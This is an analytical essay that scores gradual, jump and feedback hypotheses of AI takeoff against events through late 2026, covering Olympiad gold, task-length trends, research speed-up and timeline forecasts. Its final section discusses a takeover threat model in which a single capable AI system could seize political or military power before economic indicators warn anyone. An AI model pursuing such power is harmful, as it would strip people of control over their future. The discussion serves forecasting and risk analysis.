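| Forbids | A leap in capability with no earlier rise in the pace of research; in the strong version, software progress that slows under full automation well below any ceiling | Economy-wide transformation within a few years of the necessary capability; sudden mass unemployment after a laboratory milestone |
| Merely permits | A takeoff of weeks or decades; ordinary output growth while the loop runs inside laboratories | Any path of benchmark scores; rapid automation of separate tasks; very wide but shallow use |
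| Free parameters | r; how far thought replaces compute; initial speed-up; retraining time; ceiling | Number of decades; measure of adoption; gain per adopter; what counts as a discontinuity that ends the framework |
| Telling observations | Software progress while compute is flat; whether equal gains take less and less time; whether small experiments predict large ones | Share of work hours and of whole processes that AI handles; output where legal barriers fall; employment after full automation of a field |

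## Scoring the hypotheses against events up to December 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky gave few firm numerical forecasts in 2021, but several of the events they discussed have since happened. They both gave odds on nearly the same question for only one of the tests. For the rest, a forecaster has to convert one of their remarks into a probability or supply her own.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

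The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave a probability of less than 8% that an AI would be able to win gold, under the contestants' time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave a probability of more than 16% that an AI would have this ability by the end of 2025. Christiano later said he would treat Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

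In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-level score for solving five of the six problems. OpenAI's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A commenter on Christiano's post at first doubted that this met the exact terms, but a prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, it would have been 92/84, or only 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour.

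Christiano had also said that his probability of a hard takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. The first update looks generous given the limits he listed for the test. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. The field had attracted little investment, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about crowded fields, and it had too little economic value to test whether money flows to important problems.

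Other people made better forecasts than Yudkowsky and Christiano. One commenter gave 30%, and the prediction market stood at 58% until a trader pushed it down to 40%. Someone who said 40% beat Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.5 and Christiano by a factor of 5, without needing an opinion about takeoff. The test probably measured knowledge of automated mathematics more than anything else.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, he counted problem 3 instead. Under this rule, the hardest problem in 2024 was problem 3, which DeepMind's AlphaProof failed to solve, although it solved problem 6. In 2025 it was problem 6, which neither company's system solved. The outcome Christiano thought unlikely therefore did not happen,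 but this gives him no advantage over Yudkowsky, who gave no probability for it.

DeepMind's 2024 systems had reached the silver standard, with far more time than contestants get. Moving from silver to gold in a year is fast, but silver was a visible intermediate step, so the Olympiad result is some evidence for fast progress over slow progress and very little evidence for or against jumps.

### The Riemann hypothesis

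A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, when world output was still growing by about 3% a year. In September 2021, Christiano put the chance of an automated proof before sustained 7% growth at one in three, and Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40% or 65%, depending on whether the end came within five years.

Yudkowsky's figures need converting before they can be compared with Christiano's. Yudkowsky did not expect AI to produce 7% growth before the end, so for him the two events nearly coincide, apart from a small chance that growth reaches 7% for some other reason. The five years ended in September 2026, which leaves his 65%. Christiano's figure is one in three, so the ratio is 1.95 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor.

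Even that ratio is probably too high, because Christiano soon added that a proof coming first would not surprise him much. If that amounts to a 50% chance of a proof coming first, the ratio falls to 1.3. A forecaster who started with 20% on the jump hypothesis and 80% on the gradual one would now give the jump hypothesis between 25% and 33%.

Yudkowsky had his own doubts about the test, because he suspected that existing methods might be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis while still falling far short of general intelligence. Christiano said the test would have meant more to him if one design could not be scaled up, a clever change produced one that could, and the new design then proved something like the Riemann hypothesis. How the system was developed therefore matters more than the theorem it proves. Neither man said how much human help an "automated" proof could involve.

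### Spending, single ideas and coding income

Yudkowsky would suspect that Christiano was right once spending on one AI project reached $50 billion. He would start to be surprised earlier, if general AI took more money than a single factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Christiano thought $100 billion for a single model was only a slightly high estimate.

Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run, and no run is known to have cost as much as $50 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each spent more than that on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. But that money supports many models and their daily use by customers, so it doesn't count as the cost of a single run.

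The growth in investment still deserves some weight. In 2021 Christiano put yearly spending on AI research at about $10 billion and expected it to be closer to trillions by the time of takeoff, with steep rises in company valuations and a scramble for chips. Yudkowsky replied that his view all but ruled this out. Investment has since risen a long way towards Christiano's figure but has not reached trillions a year, so what Yudkowsky all but ruled out has not yet happened. A ratio of 2 to 1 for the gradual hypothesis seems reasonable, but it is a judgement.

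Christiano did less well on Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. He expected competition to erode its markup, but its gross margin rose from about 65% in its 2022 financial year to 75% in 2025. This counts somewhat against his view that well-funded rivals catch up quickly. But Yudkowsky declined to make a counter-forecast, so there is no ratio to calculate.

Another of Christiano's bad signs was a single idea that helped as much as a more than fourfold increase in compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a fourfold gain equals 16 months of progress at the usual rate. At the fivefold yearly gain that METR assumed for early 2026, it equals about ten months. Such an idea would count seriously against Christiano's view, but it would still be far smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted.

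The best candidate is the training of models to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI introduced publicly in September 2024. The gains in mathematics and programming were large, but they are hard to convert into training compute because these models also use much more compute on each answer. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought a big expansion of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method behind such training, might bring very fast progress that year. By August he judged that progress on software tasks was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

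Christiano allowed that a single innovation might help on an important task as much as making the model ten times larger, provided that most of the progress came from elsewhere. Reasoning training still probably favours Yudkowsky by about 1.5 to 1, because he expected more advances on the scale of the transformer.

Yudkowsky conceded a point to Christiano over an earlier single idea, the Atari program EfficientZero. He had first thought that it flatly contradicted Christiano's view. Within weeks, the estimated gain had fallen to about fourfold, which Yudkowsky accepted as ordinary software progress over two years, and DeepMind had published similar results. Christiano argued that his view had predicted these dull outcomes more strongly, and Yudkowsky replied, "you win a Bayes point". Yudkowsky didn't say how much the point was worth, but a cautious likelihood ratio would be 1.2 to 1 in Christiano's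 favor.

Christiano sketched a path for income from coding tools in which he expected Codex to rise quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Starting from $10 million at the end of 2021, that gives $160 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic reported that its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after general release. That one product was therefore earning more than six times the projected figure.

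The projection was far too low, but the rise was not necessarily a jump. Going from $10 million to $1 billion in four years requires a doubling about every seven months, which is consistent with smooth exponential growth. Yudkowsky had proposed betting on "literally anything else" against Christiano's predicted path, and he would have won. But the result doesn't support the jump hypothesis, because its probability was spread too widely for any one outcome to count much in its favor, so a ratio of 1 seems right.

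Several other forecasts from that autumn have resolved but don't give a likelihood ratio. Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of achieving full self-driving by 2024, and it didn't. His median guess for 2024 was real-time machine translation as good as a fairly skilled bilingual's, which was roughly right. Yudkowsky had also thought good machine translation was within reach, so that result doesn't favor either of them.

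### Task lengths

METR's task-length series has many more data points than the 2021 tests, which are few and mostly about single events. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

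Greenblatt's figures run to August 2025. For November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
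| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10 times |

A single large jump should stand out in such a series, but the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used is useless here, because ten years of trend at the latest rate is 33 doublings, a gain of about ten billion times. A more sensible threshold is two years of trend, which would take a model from week-long tasks to tasks that occupy a person for two years. No release has made such a jump. If the chance of one by now was 20% under the jump hypothesis and 5% under the gradual hypothesis, its absence favours the gradual hypothesis by 95/80, or about 1.2 to 1.

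Smaller jumps could escape notice because the measurements of very long tasks are weak. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 took at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The tasks come from about 80 families of similar problems, so the suite contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests (METR, 2026). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in May, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, so a large jump beyond that point would have been hard to distinguish from a small one.

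The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less secure, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would shift them by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in about four months, so a jump of that size could be an error in the timings.

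The shrinking doubling time matters more for the feedback hypothesis. If each doubling took about 10% less time than the one before, which roughly fits the last three rows of the table, all the remaining doublings would happen within the next three years. But a single change of pace in 2024 fits nearly as well. The latest doubling time is only 18% shorter than the figure for 2025, and METR changed its tasks in between. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which is the kind of curve a self-accelerating process would produce.

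Faster progress since 2024 may also have an ordinary explanation. Developers were moving compute into reinforcement learning from a very low base, and they can't keep multiplying its share once it is a large part of the total. If that explains the faster progress, the doubling time should lengthen again, whereas feedback should keep shortening it.

Even continued shrinking would not settle the matter. In the earlier example of a task with independent steps, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task that a system can finish with a 50% success rate. A model's horizon could therefore rise sharply because it learned to catch and fix its own mistakes, even if research went no faster than before.

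The trend also mainly covers work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. These results favour a slower feedback loop, because choosing what to test is a large part of research. They are weaker evidence for slow diffusion, because that hypothesis doesn't predict how capabilities will develop in the laboratory.

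### A capability index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is less tied to software. It combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. In December 2025 Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that.

By the end of 2025, the steeper slope had put the best models nearly 12 points above the old line, or about a year and a half ahead of it. Epoch tested for a change of slope, and the gap built up over twenty months rather than through a leap by one model, though an observer who saw only the two endpoints might call it a jump.

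A single change of slope is weak evidence of feedback. Feedback should make the line keep bending upwards, while a one-off improvement such as reasoning training should leave two straight segments, and data with only one break fit both. So Epoch's result, like the Olympiad result, mainly distinguishes fast progress from slow. It also isn't independent of METR's series, since both measure many of the same skills in the same models.

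### Research speed-up

The feedback hypothesis makes its most direct prediction about the pace of research. Christiano's 2021 forecast included a point at which AI doubles the pace of AI research. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That month, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already accelerating research at one laboratory.

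Christiano's milestone was about the whole field, so a doubling at one company would not quite meet it. Outsiders also can't check a redacted study, and "might" allows for a much smaller number. But if the estimate is right, the doubling has happened at one of the leading laboratories while world growth is still ordinary.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a more controlled method. METR randomly assigned researchers to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

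Random assignment removes the worry that better researchers choose better tools. But the pilot compares one model with another rather than with unaided work, and running time is unusually easy to measure. If such work took up a third of a researcher's time and nothing else changed, research as a whole would be only 1.17 times as fast.

These estimates help to separate the feedback hypothesis from the jump hypothesis, because feedback requires a rise like this one and a jump could happen without it. Given the doubts about the twofold figure, a ratio of 2 to 1 for feedback over a jump seems about right. The gradual hypothesis in Christiano's form gets the same ratio over a jump, because he expected the loop to start weakly and strengthen.

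The estimates do not show that the loop can sustain itself. More chips and staff may account for part of the acceleration, and research speed could double once even if returns were too low for an explosion. Another doubling by the middle of 2027 would fit Christiano's sketch of ever shorter doublings, while a long period at twice the old speed would count against it.

### The score sheet

The ratios below compare the gradual hypothesis with the jump hypothesis. Only the first comes directly from odds that both men stated.

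| Evidence | Ratio | Basis | What it mostly separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2 for jump | Stated odds | Fast progress from slow |
| Riemann proof before 7% growth | 1.3 to 1.95 for jump | Stated odds, converted by judgement | Mathematical ability from economic effect |
| Reasoning training as a single large idea | 1.5 for jump | Judgement | Large insights from many small ones |
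| EfficientZero turning out ordinary | 1.2 for gradual | Conceded in words; number is judgement | Large insights from many small ones |
| Growth of investment in AI | 2 for gradual | Judgement | A heavily funded path from a neglected one |
| Income from coding tools | 1 | Judgement | Fast progress from slow |
| No two-year break in task lengths | 1.2 for gradual | Judgement | A jump from smooth progress |
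| Faster research at one laboratory | 2 for gradual | Judgement | Feedback from a jump |

Multiplying the rows gives a likelihood ratio between 1 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 in favor of the gradual hypothesis. A forecaster who gave the jump hypothesis 20% in 2021, and the gradual hypothesis the rest, would now give the jump hypothesis between 14% and 20%. This result is fragile, because changing the investment row from 2 to 1 would make the evidence favor the jump hypothesis slightly or moderately.

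Multiplying the rows assumes that they are independent, and the two mathematical results clearly aren't. Once an AI had won Olympiad gold, both men would have raised their odds on a harder proof. If Christiano had gone to 60% and Yudkowsky to 70%, the Riemann row would shrink to 1.17, and the overall ratio would be about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the gradual hypothesis. The problem is worse in the research row, because the METR study, the AI Futures Project's estimate and the uplift pilot all bear on the same acceleration, and at least two of them involve Anthropic's models. Giving each its own factor of 2 would turn a ratio of 2 into 8.

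Choosing the measure afterwards is just as damaging. With spending, a gradualist could count company budgets and say the $50 billion threshold had been passed, while an opponent could insist on counting a single training run. With coding tools, Christiano's defenders could point to how smooth the rise was, and his critics to how large it was. Fixing the measure and the threshold beforehand would prevent this. One option is a tenfold rise in METR's time horizon on the same tasks within six months. At the November 2026 rate, the horizon should grow about 3.2-fold in that time, so a tenfold rise would be a year's growth in six months and would exceed the trend by more than the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler found possible.

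Crediting a hypothesis for an event it merely permitted is harder to notice, because the hypothesis was compatible with the event. Ordinary world economic growth in 2026 is an example. Narayanan, Kapoor and Yudkowsky all expected it, and Christiano expected fast growth to come late, so he had no reason to expect fast growth by 2026 either. Each can cite the growth figures as a success, so the figures give very little support to any one of their views over the others.

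## Turning a prior over takeoff into a forecast of dates

A forecaster can be certain that takeoff will be gradual and still not know whether it will begin next year or in 2060. Each hypothesis describes the order in which events would happen, and she can date them only by estimating how fast the early ones are progressing.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether events might begin in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that in the 2025 case "some important underlying assumptions" would have failed. He was imagining that Google alone would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and that the field would be so well funded that the main limit was the supply of skilled people. His account of takeoff stays the same whether spending grows quickly or slowly, but the dates change a lot. If yearly spending on AI research started at his 2021 figure of $10 billion,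 it would reach $1 trillion in about 2028 if it doubled every year, about 2041 if it doubled every three years, and about 2055 if it doubled every five.

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster has to choose a level for it to reach. In November 2026 AI agents could finish week-long tasks about half the time, and the length of task they could finish at that rate was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace they would reach year-long tasks in about 20 months and ten-year tasks a year later. Nobody knows which of these lengths matters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts this as a huge weakness of such forecasts, because it is unclear at what task length, if any, a company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI.

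Feedback shortens only the time remaining after it begins. Suppose AI is five years away at the current pace, and research becomes twice as fast after three years. The last two years of work then take one, so AI arrives after four years. Even if research became a thousand times faster at that point, AI could not arrive in less than three years. The jump hypothesis instead adds some chance of arrival in every year, including the first. Slow diffusion doesn't change when the capability arrives, but it delays the resulting changes in the economy.

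### Adding a jump to a trend

Suppose a trend implies a 25% chance that AI reaches some level within five years, and each year also has an independent 3% chance of a jump that takes AI there regardless of the trend. AI misses the level only if the trend falls short and all five years pass without a jump, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.97⁵, or about 64%. The chance of reaching the level is therefore about 36%.

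The trend might also stall, for example because investors lose patience or chips run short. If a stall has a 30% chance of keeping the trend from getting there in time, the trend's contribution falls from 25% to 17.5%.

| Yearly chance of a sufficient jump | Chance by year five | Chance by year five if the trend may stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% | 18% |
| 1% | 29% | 22% |
| 3% | 36% | 29% |
| 10% | 56% | 51% |

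The first row uses the average rate at which AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in past technologies, and it adds less than half a percentage point. A forecaster who uses 3% therefore needs a reason to think that AI is about thirty times as prone to such jumps, or that smaller ones would be enough. Smaller ones might be enough late in the trend, since a jump equal to ten years of progress at the trend rate is sufficient if ten years remain but not if thirty do. The yearly chance of a sufficient jump should then rise as the trend advances, so a constant 3% is a simplification.

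Assuming independence is another simplification. If a stall came from a collapse in funding that also ended the search for new ideas, the 29% in the third row would fall to 25%. If a stall led researchers to look for alternatives to a failing method, the figure could rise.

Allowing for a jump changes a forecast most when transformative AI otherwise seems far off. Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train an AI comparable to the human brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Adding an independent 3% chance of a jump in every year after 2020 raises the figure for 2031 to 36% and brings the median forward to about 2036. Two people who agreed on every trend could therefore have medians about sixteen years apart if only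 one of them allowed for jumps. The same annual chance would raise a forecast of 80% within five years to only 83%.

### Priors for someone who ignores the trends

A forecaster who distrusts all the trends might spread her probability evenly over future years. The horizon she chooses then determines her forecast, as the cap determined the answer for the size of a jump. The next decade gets 10% if the horizon is 100 years, but only 1% if it is 1,000 years.

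Laplace's rule of succession uses a record of failures instead of a horizon. It assumes that each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) counts 64 failed years between the field's start at the Dartmouth conference in 1956 and the end of 2020. The rule then gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

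Davidson rejected this answer because, in 1956, the rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure becomes 99%, although nothing about the project has changed.

His "semi-informative" priors keep the failures but let the forecaster choose a more sensible starting point. She chooses when serious work began, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and how quickly failures should lower that chance. With Davidson's usual setting for the last of these, and a first-trial chance of 1/N, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials after n failures is

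m / (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. If N is 300, Davidson's central choice, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

He based N on the record of other ambitious projects. For example, he listed eleven major successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, and he also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the first year, while calling all the arguments for it fairly weak. His results for AGI by 2036 also depend on what counts as a trial:

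| What counts as a trial | First-trial chance low | Central | High | High, with work starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A percentage rise in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A percentage rise in compute for the largest systems | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The lower rows give higher chances because Davidson expected research and compute to grow quickly, so more trials would occur in the same sixteen years. He weighted the three definitions equally, assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

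The long record of failure changes this calculation only slightly. With N at 300, 64 failures lower the yearly chance of AGI from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% was therefore relying mainly on a belief that the problem had seemed likely to take centuries from the start.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's work, objects that AI research had no clear-cut first trial, so no probability assigned to it would be sensible. The objection is fair, but a forecaster can choose N without imagining a first trial. Setting N to 300 means even odds of success within 299 years of starting, and she can judge directly whether that sounds right.

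The more serious limitation, which Davidson lists himself, is that the method leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In December 2026, the central calendar-year version would give a yearly chance of 1 in 370, slightly lower than in 2020, because six more years had passed without AGI. In those years AI went from writing passable paragraphs to finishing week-long tasks about half the time. Davidson offered the number as a starting point to be adjusted using other evidence, which by now matters far more.

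### Which way to be more uncertain

People often tell forecasters who predict early dates to be less confident, and usually mean that the dates should be later. Yudkowsky disputed this inference in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written mostly as a dialogue. A character called Humbali argues that Yudkowsky puts more probability on each of the coming years than Cotra does, so to the extent that he might be wrong, he should move towards a flatter distribution and therefore towards Cotra's later median.

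Entropy measures how flat a distribution is. For equally likely years, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so 20 years have 4.3 bits and 100 years have 6.6. Yudkowsky replies by extending the spread to 100,000 years, which gives 16.6 bits and a median 50,000 years away. One might defend that median by noting that our species has taken at least 50,000 years so far. But the spread also implies 99% confidence that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, which even Humbali admits would be overconfident.

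How greater uncertainty changes the median forecast depends on the scale over which the probability is spread. A forecaster who expects AGI in 5 to 20 years and spreads her probability evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time has a median of 10 years. If she widens the range to between 1 and 100 years, the median stays at 10, while her chances of AGI within two years and of waiting more than fifty each rise from zero to 15%. If she had spread the probability evenly over the years themselves, the same widening would have moved her median from 12.5 years to about 50. Greater uncertainty makes the median later only on the second scale, and Humbali gives no reason to use that scale.

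Humbali's better argument is that Yudkowsky should give some weight to well-informed people who disagree, which does indicate which way to move his estimate. Astral Codex Ten notes that Yudkowsky once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. If he treated that as a 50% chance and gave one-quarter weight to Cotra's 10%, he would end up at 40%. Yudkowsky asks why he should defer to Humbali's friends rather than to the general public, and adds that his own estimate already allows for errors in both directions. He is right that someone has to choose the people, but if a forecaster chooses them for what they know before learning their dates, their disagreement is evidence.

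Yudkowsky separately argued against Cotra's report that the date of AGI depends on the compute available, what researchers know, and how much compute AGI needs given that knowledge. Only the first can be graphed reliably. He compared her estimate to roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain. Supercomputers reached the level Moravec had specified slightly early, but strong AI had not arrived by 2010.

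Shulman replied in the comments that compute still deserves most of the attention. It had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, and some gains in software came from having better hardware to experiment on. Others doubted that one can separate the effects of compute and software, since no realistic amount of compute would let a 1960s chatbot compete with GPT-3. A chess comparison supported both sides. To win the 1995 world computer championship, a team with modern software would have needed about 50 times less compute, while a team with modern hardware could have spent over 1,000 times less on compute. But better software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old programs gained little from extra compute.

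Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of the report's assumptions have held up against its critics, including its reliance on scaling, but that its date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. One likely reason is its assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years cuts the compute needed by a factor of 16 in a decade, whereas halving every eight months, the rate measured for language models, cuts it by a factor of about 33,000.

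Yudkowsky had predicted that the estimate would err in this direction, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computation. He also suspected that the GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of the day, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have added new training methods since, so nobody has run his exact test, but models built on that design have gone much further than he expected. He was right about the direction of Cotra's error but misjudged how it would come about, which suggests that a forecaster can sometimes correct a date without having a better model to forecast with.

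### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Current forecasts range from 2027 to the twenty-second century, partly because they concern different events. The first two rows below come from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported the estimate by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and in November Digg reported the one by his co-founder Shane Legg. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, gives the medians from the latest large survey of AI researchers.

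| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do what people typically can | About 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
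| Survey of researchers | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| Survey of researchers | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI than Legg does. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which very few humans could have done. Legg's bar is the ability of an ordinary person, so they may expect much the same progress even if they give different dates for AGI.

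The AI Futures Project's dates depend mainly on METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8 is 1.74). At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives only 1.2.

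Several of their methods extend a recent trend without assuming any further acceleration. For the first milestone in the table, extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, Anthropic's record of how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028. The project's full model, which includes further feedback, gives February 2027. Feedback therefore brings the date forward by some months, though part of the difference is because the full model usually starts from a higher estimate of AI's present research taste. The recent pace also already includes AI's help, so even the trend-based dates rest partly on feedback.

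The forecast for AI that beats top experts depends more on feedback, because the simple extrapolations are of little use beyond the first milestone. None of these methods includes an explicit chance of a jump. Including one would make little difference, since adding a 3% yearly chance to a 50% forecast for the end of 2027 raises it by less than two percentage points. The estimates by Hassabis and Legg are personal judgements and can't be divided between trends, feedback and jumps.

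These dates have moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that AIs better at research than the best humans would arrive before 2029, and by November he thought they would probably arrive in 2027. A date that has just moved by a year could easily move by another year in either direction, so the margin of error around "2027" should be wider than a single year suggests.

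The survey's answers depend heavily on wording. Its two medians are 69 years apart, although machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap partly by the time needed for economic deployment, but the survey asked when full automation would be feasible, not when it would happen. They also note that different framings of the same definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. The researchers answered in 2023, before reasoning models came out, and their median for the first question, 2047, was already 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Averaging that date with forecasts from November 2026 would mix opinions about two very different states of the field.

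### How much warning continuity would give

Continuity means that weaker systems come before the dangerous one, but they may not come long before it. If the dangerous system is one that can handle year-long tasks, the warning is the 20 months it would take to get there from week-long tasks, or about 16 months if each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the last. Progress is continuous in both cases, but a government that needs 18 months to pass a law would be in time only in the first.

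A jump that outruns the trend removes even this warning. In the example that gave a 36% chance of reaching the level by year five, 11 of the 36 percentage points came from cases in which only a jump reached it. So in about three in ten of the cases where the level is reached by then, the trend being watched would give no warning. Yudkowsky recommended planning for at most two years of warning in any case. He pointed out that some people thought aircraft and nuclear weapons were fifty years away when they were two years away.

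World output would be a particularly poor warning sign. Kokotajlo has argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that it may come before growth speeds up. AI can raise world output only once it is cheap enough to replace many workers and companies have designed products, built factories and displaced established competitors. Taking political or military power might require only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Suppose AI that could transform the economy exists in 2028 but takes four years to spread, and the point of no return comes in 2030. The growth figures would then show the change in 2032, two years too late.

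Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonisation. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not clearly take off until around 1850. Christiano replied that the change was visible earlier in Britain, where the population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries is a better signal than world output, and thought the share prices of AI companies were better still, though imperfect. Share prices can rise before any factories are finished because they respond to expectations, but they also respond to interest rates and fashion.

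Indicators closer to the research would give more warning. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments reconsider their plans when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or when it has automated more than half of AI research. At the current doubling time for task length, AI would go from one-week to three-week tasks in about six months, so a yearly review could easily miss the first trigger. The second is visible mainly inside the leading companies, which have commercial reasons not to publish it.
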